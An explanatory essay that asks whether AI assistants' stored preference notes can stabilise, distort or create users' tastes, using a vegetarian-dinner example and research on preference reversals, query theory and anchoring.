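# Can a Written Record of a User's Preferences Change Those Preferences?

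## Preference records and the three effects they might have

A preference record is any lasting store of what a person likes. Online shops and film services have long kept ratings and purchase histories to decide what to show each customer. AI assistants now keep preference records too, often as short sentences in plain language. Slovic reported in *The construction of preference* (1995) that two decades of research suggested people often form a preference while answering a question about it. So although people usually assume that a record describes tastes a person already has, it might also make her answers steadier, misstate what she likes, or give her tastes she would not otherwise have had.

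The discussion below uses an invented example. A woman who eats meat most days has a vegetarian friend staying for a week, so she asks her AI assistant for seven vegetarian dinners. The assistant supplies them and stores a note that she "prefers vegetarian cooking". A month after the friend leaves, the woman asks what she might cook on a Tuesday, and the assistant, with that note among its inputs, suggests lentil stew.

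Assistants do turn single remarks into notes of this kind. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five language models in chats on unrelated topics, such as organising a garage, in which the user mentioned in passing that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote notes for later use. Depending on the model, the remark appeared in the notes in 78% to 100% of episodes, against 0% to 5% when the user had not made it. That user was speaking in general terms, though, which the host never did. Some designers try to screen out passing wishes. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a control system for household robots, instructs the model that writes the memory to skip one-off requests, and gives "I don't want meat today" as an example.

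### What counts as a preference

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four meanings of "preference": enjoying one thing more than another, judging it better, favouring a group (as a hiring policy might), and choosing one option over another, such as soup over salad. The sense used here is the one he recommends for economics, a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the person thinks relevant and so settles her choice unless she makes a mistake. "She prefers A to B" is usually written A ≻ B, where A might be lentil stew and B roast chicken. Merely liking lentils is not a preference in this sense, because it doesn't rank them against anything else.

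Moods, needs, habits and instructions can lead to the same words or the same dinner as a preference. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, describes moods as diffuse states that may last hours or days, often without a clear cause. He describes preferences as relatively stable judgments that do not depend on current needs or goals, although needs can colour them. A hungry person needs food and may take whichever dish is ready. A habit is an action repeated in its usual setting, even when the person no longer ranks that action first. An instruction tells someone else what to do and can serve anybody's taste, as the host's instruction served her friend's diet.

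Product makers draw these distinctions differently. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how ChatGPT builds its memory in the background, lists "don't bring up Stan again" and "I'm vegetarian" together as forms of preference. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) stores a usual spending limit of forty dollars in the user's profile but keeps "only sixty dollars tonight" with that evening's task. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) ranks current requests above stored preferences, and preferences the user has stated above those the system has inferred. That ranking would protect the host if she asked for chicken, but it doesn't help her on the Tuesday, when she asks an open question that contains nothing to override the stored preference.

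The note is partly accurate. The host probably did prefer lentil stew to roast chicken, all things considered, while her friend was at the table, but she preferred chicken otherwise. The assistant recorded the preference for stew without noting that it depended on her friend being there.

### Three forms of record

The simplest preference record is a rating history, a list of items with the stars or clicks the user gave them. A recommender system, software that picks items for each user from a large catalogue, can use this list directly by finding people with similar ratings.

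More often it compresses the list into a numerical profile. In a common design, the system learns a row of numbers for each user and each item, multiplies the user's row by the item's row entry by entry, adds up the products and ranks the items by their totals. Suppose the host's profile is (0.2, 0.8), lentil stew is (0.1, 0.9) and roast chicken is (0.9, 0.1). Stew scores 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74 and chicken scores 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the system puts stew at the top of her page. Real profiles have many more entries, and an entry rarely has a meaning that anyone could put into words.

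A preference summary describes a user's preferences in sentences instead of numbers. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed making these descriptions short and clear enough for the user to review and edit, and basing recommendations on them alone. *SteerEval* (2026) calls such systems natural-language-profile recommenders and notes that most of them generate the text from reviews or from a user's past interactions.

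An assistant with memory uses its record to write answers rather than to rank a fixed catalogue. The software adds stored details to the model's input at the start of a new conversation or when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once said that they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Users seldom ask the assistant to save such details. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the system had made over 95% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory unprompted.

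### Stabilise, distort, manufacture

A record *stabilises* when it makes a person's answers vary less from one occasion to the next without changing their average. Suppose somebody asks the host every few months how much she likes vegetarian dinners, on a scale from 1 to 10. Without the record she answers 4, 7, 5 and 8; with it she answers 6, 6, 5 and 7. The average is 6 both times, but the variance falls from 2.5 to 0.5. Steadier answers don't necessarily mean a firmer taste, since she may just remember her last answer.

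A record *distorts* when the record itself, or what the person reports, differs from a preference that has not changed. The line "prefers vegetarian cooking" distorts from the day the guest leaves. It would also distort if the host read it and told a colleague that she is "mostly vegetarian these days", while still ranking roast chicken first.

To *manufacture* a preference is to create one that the person would not have had without the record. After a year of lentil suggestions, the host ranks the stew first even when both dishes are equally available. If the assistant had never stored the line, she would still rank the chicken first. Let P₁ be her ranking with the record and P₀ the ranking she would have had at the same moment without it. Manufacture means that P₁ differs from P₀. Distortion means that P₁ and P₀ agree, but the record or her report differs from them.

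Under these definitions, a distorting record can become accurate by manufacturing the preference it misdescribed. Anyone who checked the host's note after that year would find it correct, so a record's accuracy today doesn't prove that it had no effect. A record can also manufacture a preference by preserving one that would otherwise have faded. If the friend's visit had really converted the host for a while, but she would have drifted back to meat by spring without the assistant's suggestions, then her vegetarian taste in the summer is due to the record. This is not stabilising in the sense above, because the centre of her answers is no longer where it would have been without the record.

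### Four things that can change

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from running together the record, what the person reports, what she does and what she prefers.

The record can omit preferences that the person would readily report. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), a language model wrote user profiles from reviews. The average rating in the data was 4 out of 5, and the vast majority of the profiles contained only likes. The reviewers presumably had dislikes too, but had written little about them.

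People's reported preferences can differ from their behaviour. In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn. People with a popcorn habit ate the same amount whether it was fresh or stale, but only in the cinema. According to *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023), these habitual eaters said that they disliked the stale popcorn. A system that logged only how much they ate would have recorded them as satisfied with it.

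The amount of stale popcorn people ate fits two explanations. They may have eaten it merely out of habit, in which case the report showed their true preference. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* offers the other explanation, that regular eaters feel a film is incomplete without popcorn and put up with the taste for the sake of the occasion, so they preferred stale popcorn to none. The host's dinners are just as ambiguous. If she cooks lentil stew three times in a month, she may have come to like it best, or she may have been tired and taken the first suggestion on the screen.

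Even a real change of ranking leaves something open, because a ranking of dishes rests partly on beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out a model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the value of an option X is an average over the ways things might turn out:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here w is a possible outcome, P(w | X) is how likely the person thinks it is if she takes X, and u(w) is how much she values it. Suppose the host learns from the suggestions that lentil stew takes twenty minutes and costs very little. U(stew) rises because her probabilities have changed, though u has not. If she instead comes to care about eating without meat, u itself changes. Either change counts as manufacture if the record caused it, since her ranking of the dishes differs from what it would have been. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker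 argued in 1977 that a wide range of apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion, come down to changes in prices, income and information. If they were right, a record could change what people rank highest only by changing their beliefs. The encyclopedia cites cases such as growing up as reason to doubt that changes in belief can explain so much, since it would be strange to say that only a person's beliefs about the activities had changed.

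### Two routes from the record to the person

A record might change a person's preferences even if she never sees it, because the system acts on it and so changes the options she chooses from. Cahyono measured the first step, the record's effect on the system, by adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to an assistant's memory. In the most affected model, the share of answers that left out something critical to the user's decision rose from 16% to 64%; in the least affected, it rose from 4% to 12%. Assistants also apply stored preferences where they don't fit. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight current models the same preference and the same request in two situations, which differed in such things as who the recommendation was for. Only one of the situations called for using the preference. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations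 in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. Such an assistant might well keep suggesting lentils when the host is cooking for a visitor who wants steak.

The other way a record might change the host's preferences is through her reading it. She opens her settings, finds "prefers vegetarian cooking" and takes it as information about herself. She couldn't read a numerical profile this way, but she can read a preference summary, and the large assistants now show theirs. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can view and correct, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a list of topics that they can open, edit or delete. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such logs hold what a system inferred the user meant more than what the user said. The evidence on that point is mixed. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026),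 in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found that 84% of 2,050 ChatGPT memories had a direct basis in what the user had said. But the host's note also has a basis in what she said, and it still leaves out why she said it.

An assistant's reply often combines the two routes. OpenAI illustrates memory with a request for a Singapore itinerary. The personalised answer lists the user's "known constraints", including a taste for wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning, before proposing anything, so the user receives both a description of themselves and a plan shaped by the record. To find out which of the two had an effect, a researcher would have to separate them, for instance by letting the record shape the suggestions without mentioning it, or by showing people the record while leaving the suggestions unchanged.

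### The same person without the record

Any claim that a record changed someone compares that person with the record to the same person at the same time without it, and nobody can observe both. Comparing the host before and after cannot isolate the record's effect, because tastes change by themselves and a week of good vegetarian food might have won her over without the assistant. Comparing users who have such a note with users who do not has a similar problem, because the first group includes many people who asked for vegetarian recipes. The standard remedy is to assign the record at random across many people and then, under identical conditions, ask them what they prefer or watch them choose from the same dishes.

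A ChatGPT user can easily check how stored memories affect an answer by asking the same question in an unpersonalised temporary chat, which ignores them. But this test can't show how the record has affected her preferences, because any changes caused by months of earlier suggestions would remain when she opens the temporary chat.

The "without" condition must also differ only in lacking the record, which is hard to arrange. In four of the five models Cahyono tested, later answers left out critical items clearly more often when the model had written a note about the anxious user than when it had no earlier chat. The increase was clear in only one model when the comparison was with the same chat minus the remark. Part of the note's apparent effect therefore came from having had a conversation at all. Likewise, the host should be compared with a woman who had the same guest, asked for the same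 recipes and cooked the same seven dinners, but whose assistant wrote nothing down.

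## Constructed preferences and the way of asking

Psychologists use *elicitation* to mean any procedure for getting a preference out of a person, such as offering a choice or asking for a rating or a price. If the host had a settled ranking of dinners, every procedure should produce the same ranking. A *constructed preference*, which she forms while answering, may depend on the procedure. The best-known evidence for construction comes from experiments with bets, because a few numbers describe a bet completely and the options stay identical across questions.

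### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, asked people about pairs of bets such as this one. The safe bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1. The long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays:

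Safe bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 = $3.86

Long shot: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 = $3.85

A safe bet and a long shot can be worth almost the same on average, so a sensible person could prefer either. But many people choose the safe bet when they can have only one, then ask a higher price for the long shot when selling each bet separately, a pattern called preference reversal.

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted that people would reverse their preferences between bets when asked for prices instead of choices. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, they had 173 students choose between imaginary bets, one safe and one a long shot, and about an hour later name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Indifference alone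 doesn't explain the reversals, because students preferred the safe bet about as strongly in the choices they later contradicted (an average of 3.10 on a four-point scale) as in those they later upheld (3.06).

People make slips, of course, and some mismatches would turn up even if everyone had one true ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what slips alone could produce. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that people report the wrong ranking at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Then sort the answers into four shares:

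- a: chose the safe bet and priced it higher (0.085)
- b: chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher (0.425)
- c: chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher (0.031)
- d: chose the long shot and priced it higher (0.459)

The two slip rates cancel out and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits.

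Random error still plays some part. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, reproduced the standard pattern and found that people took longer over choices they went on to contradict. They attribute reversals to imprecise evaluations and a tendency to overprice long shots. Collins and James (2015) also attribute reversals to both how people give their answers and random variation in choice.

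Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to eliminate careless answers. Fourteen men played for real money and went through the bets three times. Before the final round of choices, the experimenter reminded each man which bets he had picked before and asked whether he still preferred them. Before the final round of prices, the experimenter told him his earlier prices. Six of the men still reversed at every opportunity, and another five did so sometimes. In effect, the men heard a small record of their own preferences, and most still gave prices that conflicted with their choices. This may be because they heard only their old choices while choosing and only their old prices while pricing.

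Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one participant who had faced the pair above, with prizes of 400 and 1,600 points. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, yet his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Lichtenstein showed him how these answers could lose him points. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and buy the safe bet back for 401. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem and said he might change something, but he could not find an answer to change. He said he would still be happier playing the safe bet, and that cutting the price of the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational".

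The pattern also appeared among gamblers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), 44 volunteers at a Las Vegas casino completed a game run by a professional dealer, using their own money. With bets that favoured the player, they chose the safe bet 229 times but priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). After choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 10% of the time. With bets that favoured the house, players offered more to get rid of the long shot even after choosing it. Wanting to keep and play the long shots could have raised their prices in the first set of bets, but it would have worked against the reversal in the second.

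The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit these findings as applied to economics. Slovic reports that they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the possibility that people behave oddly because the experimenters are psychologists. They paid participants for real outcomes, allowed them to say they were indifferent, and controlled for income and task order, but the reversals persisted. Among people who chose the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56% without real stakes and 70% with them, so stronger incentives seemed to make reversals more common.

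### When equivalent questions give different rankings

*Procedure invariance* is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking of options. Weight behaves this way, because the heavier of two stones on a pan balance is also the heavier on a sliding scale. If the assumption holds for prices, a person whose lowest selling price for a bet is $5 would prefer the bet to $4 and prefer $6 to the bet.

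A reversal doesn't by itself prove that procedure invariance fails, because the person's preferences might instead be circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sum of money between the person's two prices. For the man in the interview, that sum could be 475 points. If he took the long shot over 475 points, and 475 points over the safe bet, his choices would agree with his prices and his preferences would be circular. If he took 475 points over the long shot, he would have overpriced the long shot, which he had said was worth 550. If he took the safe bet over 475 points, he would have underpriced the safe bet. Only 10% of the reversals in their experiment were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpriced" only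 means that the price disagrees with the choice. The test cannot show which of the two, if either, reflected the person's real preference.

One explanation is *compatibility*: people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people pricing a bet start from the prize and adjust down for the odds, but they tend to adjust too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, where they need to go only from $4 to $3.86, but it matters for the long shot, where they need to go from $16 to $3.85. In the 1971 experiment, students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets. The kind of price requested also made a difference. Other students, asked for the most they would pay to buy a bet, priced long shots 4 cents below expected value and reversed less often.

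If matching units cause reversals, prizes with no stated cash value should reduce them. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced some of the money with prizes such as a week's free cinema or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility also doesn't depend on risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher cash value on the larger, later one.

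The reversals that remained with cinema passes and dinners suggest that something else contributes. *Prominence* is the tendency for the most important attribute to weigh more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. If someone wrote that the programme that saved more lives would match its rival at a cost of $40 million, when it actually cost $55 million, the answer implied a preference for the cheaper rival. Judged this way, only 4% of this second group favoured the programme that saved more lives. Choosing the option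 that is best on the most important attribute is easy to do and to justify, whereas matching requires people to work out how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the most important attribute counted for more in ratings than in matching or pricing, but less than in choices. Preference records draw on all of these kinds of answer. A click is a choice from a list, a star is a rating, and a stated budget is a judgment about money. It seems to follow that a service that learns from a user's clicks could reach different conclusions about her priorities than one that learns from her budgets, even though neither has misread her and she has not changed her mind.

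### Reasons that come to mind first

Compatibility and prominence describe how people weigh information in front of them. When the host thinks about dinner, she usually has no facts laid out for her and has to remember what she liked about lentils. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, treat a preference as the result of such remembering. On their account, people ask themselves a series of questions as they remember, usually without noticing. They tend to gather the points for an option before the points against it, or the reverse, depending on the task. Someone selling a house thinks first of its good features, while a buyer may begin with its faults.

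The order in which people recall reasons matters because remembering some things temporarily makes competing things harder to remember, as when hearing your old telephone number makes it harder to recall the new one. People therefore think of more reasons for the option they consider first, which shifts their preference toward it. This account is known as *query theory*. Columbia Business School's introduction to query theory and aspect listing gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 card in a week. A person's choice can depend on whether she first thinks of a book she wants to read now or first thinks that she needs nothing at the moment.

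The psychologist Stephen Hoch tested the effect of order in the 1980s. He asked people to list reasons they would buy a product and reasons they would not, and varied which they gave first. People produced more reasons for whichever side came first, and those who began with reasons for buying were more likely to predict that they would buy. When Hoch had people wait between listing their reasons and making the prediction, the reasons given second carried more weight instead.

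Other support for the theory is less secure. Weber and Johnson cite work by Eldar Shafir, who found that people focus on an option's merits when choosing and on its faults when rejecting. Later attempts to reproduce parts of that work have failed, though Shafir disputes how well they tested it. Query theory makes no direct prediction about the bets, since a person reading the odds and prizes doesn't need to retrieve them from memory.

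The theory suggests that reading a preference summary first could set the order in which reasons come to mind. The host reads her note and thinks first that lentils are cheap and that her friend enjoyed them. She thinks of the crisp skin of a roast chicken later, or not at all. This is an inference, since Hoch's participants produced their own reasons and did not read descriptions of themselves. The nearest evidence that Weber and Johnson report comes from an online shop. People who first saw a page with a cloud background, which brought comfort to mind, more often chose a comfortable, expensive sofa over a cheaper one.

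An experimenter could test the inference by asking people to write down their thoughts in order as they decide, with and without the summary on the screen. If the theory is right, people who see the summary should list more thoughts that favour the recorded taste, and list them earlier. Asking people to list reasons for the other dish first should weaken the effect. Hoch's delay result also suggests that the effect of a single reading would fade quickly. It might determine Tuesday's dinner without changing the host's general ranking, unless the assistant repeated the description every time she asked.

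### Preferences that people discover or already have

Plott came to accept that the reversals were real, but he did not accept that people lack preferences. In 1996 he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which attributes the reversals to inexperience. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar task act on impulse and with little understanding of it. As they gain practice, feedback and a reason to care, he thought, their choices come to reflect preferences they had all along, and eventually they also learn to anticipate that other people will act sensibly.

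Some experiments with bets fit his view. Slovic, a leading advocate of the view that preferences are constructed, reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) compared people's choices in paired market and non-market settings to find out what caused the difference. It examined pay, repetition, feedback, information and the form of the question.

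The economist John List looked for the same effect of experience outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave each participant one of two souvenirs and offered to exchange it for the other. Because he assigned the souvenirs at random, about half of the participants should have wanted to exchange. In his 2003 results, about 45% of professional dealers exchanged, compared with only about 23% of ordinary visitors, and visitors who were frequent traders behaved much like the dealers. Dealers may be unusual people to begin with, but List later encouraged randomly chosen collectors to trade, and they too became less reluctant to part with what they had. His experiments concern reluctance to give up a possession, a different anomaly from preference reversal, so they support Plott's general claim about experience more than they explain the reversals observed with bets.

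It remains unclear whether people in a market discover their preferences or learn to keep their answers consistent. The man in the interview could have escaped the losing cycle by pricing the long shot at 399 points, and a market that penalised him would have pushed him to do so, even though he had just said that such a price would not be genuine. A stronger test of Plott's hypothesis would start people with different prices for the same thing and see whether those prices converged with experience. Studies of anchored prices come close to this test, and Weber and Johnson cite evidence that an irrelevant number can still influence people's prices after market feedback.

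Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had done much of the research on construction, made a different objection in 2008. He argued that people also have *inherent preferences*, dispositions to like or dislike things that exist before anyone asks and even before the person has encountered the thing, such as a disposition to love a food she has never tasted. In Simonson's example, a shopper who sees soft, medium and firm pillows may pick the medium one because it is in the middle, but once she lies on it, whether she likes it depends on how it feels and no longer on the other two. Experiments that end at the moment of choice would miss this. In later work with Aner Sela, Simonson compared identical and fraternal twins and found signs of inheritance in several tastes, including those for chocolate and jazz. The way a researcher phrases a question can't create an inherited disposition, although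 it can still affect a particular choice.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have mostly studied different things. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People rarely get to repeat those decisions, and each requires trade-offs between unlike things. Plott's account works best when people buy a good often and quickly notice if it disappoints them, and Simonson's works best for qualities that people sense on contact, such as flavour or firmness. Weber and Johnson themselves hold that preferences are neither made from nothing each time nor completely stable. The host's dinners involve both settled and unsettled preferences, since she knows whether she enjoys roast chicken but may never have decided how much flavour she would give up to save money or spare an animal.

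### From one answer to "the user prefers"

The experiments on elicitation suggest an argument against taking preference summaries at face value:

1. A system learns what a user prefers through some particular way of asking, such as an open request, a choice from a list or a rating.
2. For some preferences, an equivalent way of asking would have produced a different ranking.
3. The summary keeps the ranking and drops the way of asking.
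4. People and models later use the summary to answer questions that come in other forms.
5. So, for those preferences, the summary presents the answer to one way of asking as the user's preference in general.

The first premise is hard to deny, since even a system that only observes behaviour records choices people made from the options they had. The bets and the road-safety programmes support the second, but only for "some preferences". The third describes a common design, but a designer could instead store "chose the cheaper of two hotels when shown prices" rather than "prefers cheap hotels". The fourth follows from the purpose of a summary. Whether the argument holds in a particular case therefore depends on whether the second premise is true of that case.

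The argument gives no reason to distrust a record of a strong, familiar taste. Suppose the host has eaten roast chicken and lentil stew for years and much prefers the chicken. She would choose it from a menu, give it more stars, and pay more for it even if the two cost the same to make. An assistant that recorded "prefers roast chicken to lentil stew" from any one of these answers would correctly predict the others. The actual note about her is wrong because she asked for the recipes on behalf of a guest. Asking about her own taste in a second way would have exposed that mistake, because her preference was stable.

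Suppose she is considering a weekly vegetable box, which she has never bought. A local farm offers six items of excellent quality, and a supermarket offers ten ordinary ones at the same price. Quality matters most to her. When her assistant asks which box she wants, she picks the farm's, and the assistant notes that she "prefers high-quality local produce". If it had instead asked how many items the farm box would need to be as good as the supermarket's, she might have said eight. The farm box has only six, so that answer ranks the supermarket box higher, and the assistant would have noted that she "prefers value for money". The example is invented, but the prominence effect predicts answers like these.

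Neither note would be a distortion in the strict sense, because she may have had no ranking of the boxes until the assistant asked. But the word "prefers" is a mistake, because it leads a reader to expect the same answer however the question is asked. Plott and Simonson would reply that she will find out what she likes once the boxes arrive, and they may be right if she tries both. If the assistant acts on its note and orders only from the farm, she will learn only about the farm's vegetables.

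## Anchoring by displayed scores

An answer can depend on the kind of question, and also on an *anchor*, a value seen before answering that pulls the answer towards itself. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the actual figure. People who had seen higher numbers gave higher estimates, although they could see that the wheel had produced the numbers by chance.

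Services that record people's preferences often show them scores based on those records. For example, a film service may use a viewer's past ratings to predict how much she will like a film, then show her the prediction beside the stars she clicks to rate it. If seeing the prediction moves her rating closer to it, the record of her past ratings has influenced the next rating added to it.

People might follow a displayed score for reasons other than anchoring. Suppose a recipe app shows the host "4.5 stars, predicted for you" above a lentil stew, and she rates it 4 when she would otherwise have said 3. If she has never cooked the stew, the score is evidence about how it will taste, and it is sensible for her to use it. If the score is an average of other people's ratings, she may be conforming because she doesn't want to disagree with them. To isolate anchoring, experimenters use numbers that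 carry no information, or let people try the thing before asking about it. Predicted ratings are harder to interpret because a recommender usually calculates them from other people's ratings and presents them as information.

### A first price and the prices that follow it

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Any of these answers could lead to a real purchase. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest. Depending on the product, students with above-median numbers offered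 between 57% and 107% more than the rest.

More than 95% of the same students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the lower-rated one. They apparently had no firm idea what a keyboard was worth to them in dollars, but they knew they would rather have it than the trackball. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination *coherent arbitrariness* because the general level of a person's prices is arbitrary, but the differences between them make sense.

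They explain it with a student whose number ends in 25. She starts with only a rough price range for each wine, say $5 to $30 for an average bottle and $10 to $50 for a rare one. Because $25 falls inside both ranges, she could reasonably buy or refuse either bottle at that price. Suppose that, for whatever reason, she agrees to pay $25 for the average bottle. To be consistent, she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25, and both of her stated prices will be above that figure. If she had refused, she would have stated a lower price for the average bottle and could have stated a lower one for the rare bottle too.

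Students might still have misjudged products they had not tried, so the next experiments used an experience they could sample in full. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched noise for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and anyone whose minimum was below it heard the noise and was paid that price. People therefore had a reason to state their true minimum, since a higher figure could lose them a payment they would have accepted and a lower one could make them hear the noise for too little money.

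People who had seen 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had seen 10 cents and 43.9 cents for those who had seen no figure. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though people heard the noise again and saw the same range of random prices. Across all three groups, the amount people asked for rose with the length of the noise, from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for 60 seconds.

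A consistent person will produce an orderly series of prices from any starting point, so the steady rise in prices with the length of the noise doesn't show that people knew what avoiding a second of it was worth to them. In a version with longer noises and higher payments, some people priced 100 seconds first and worked up to 600, while others started at 600 and worked down. For the 300-second noise in the middle, the group working up asked for $5.56 and the group working down asked for $3.65, presumably because each had adjusted from its own first answer.

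A preference record with several entries has the same problem. If a shop notes that a customer paid $25 for an average wine, $32 for a better one and $40 for a rare one, the second and third prices may simply follow from the first, even though the entries seem to support one another. The record also hasn't necessarily stabilised her preferences, because an arbitrary first price can shift the centre of her later answers as well as reduce their spread.

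Ariely and colleagues also tested whether the first anchor mattered more than later ones. They played 44 students three different noises, each with its own anchor. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw them in reverse. By the last noise, everybody had seen the same three figures, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. If the students had treated the anchors as equally good evidence about a fair price, the order should not have mattered.

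Plott's view that people discover their preferences through experience predicts that markets will bring anchored prices together. In another of the experiments, groups of six to eight students bid against one another for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. After every round the experimenter wrote all the bids on a board. The students learned to agree with others in their group, who had all seen the same anchor, so the bids within each group drew closer together. But for a minute of noise, groups that had started with a 10-cent anchor bid an average of 67 cents, while groups that had started with a dollar bid an average of $2.11.

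### Weaker effects in later experiments

The large effects have not replicated well. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security numbers. One way to measure anchoring is the correlation between the anchor and the stated price, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a perfect line. The correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.52 in the original experiment. In the new one, when 79 students named selling prices, they ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only the correlation for a financial calculator was statistically significant. When other students named buying prices, every correlation was close to zero.

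The researchers also tried six simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Among 108 students, none of the correlations between anchor and price was significant, and the largest was 0.08. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small, and suggest that it is weaker for familiar things. They acknowledge that their goods, students and setting differed from those in the original study. The anchors also differed. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a third of participants thought that an anchor taken from their social security number was informative, so some of the original effect may have come from people looking for meaning in the number.

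Maniadis and Fabio Tufano repeated the noise experiment and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, a result they published with John List in 2014. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, to test whether trading would weaken the anchor's effect. Valuations moved closer together within trading groups, but the anchor had not shifted them before trading, even though the sample was large.

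*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchors and prices. The average correlation between the two was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in prices that anchors accounted for, which was about 7%, compared with 10% to 27% for the products in the original experiment. More recent studies tended to find smaller effects.

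The average conceals a difference that matters for recommenders. Li and colleagues sorted the anchors by how relevant they were to the item:

| Type of anchor | Average correlation with price | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Openly random | 0.21 | 23 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 0.28 | 20 |
| Relevant to the item, such as a price somebody else paid | 0.42 | 10 |

A predicted rating is much more like the relevant anchors than the random ones, so the failed replications give little reason to expect that people will ignore a predicted rating. But relevant anchors may have a stronger effect partly because people reasonably learn from them, since the price somebody else paid for a product is information about it.

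*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also found anchoring in a broader analysis of 2,601 effects from judgments of all kinds. High and low anchors moved average answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, when it was on a different dimension from the answer, and when people had a financial incentive. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that incentives made no discernible difference to prices.

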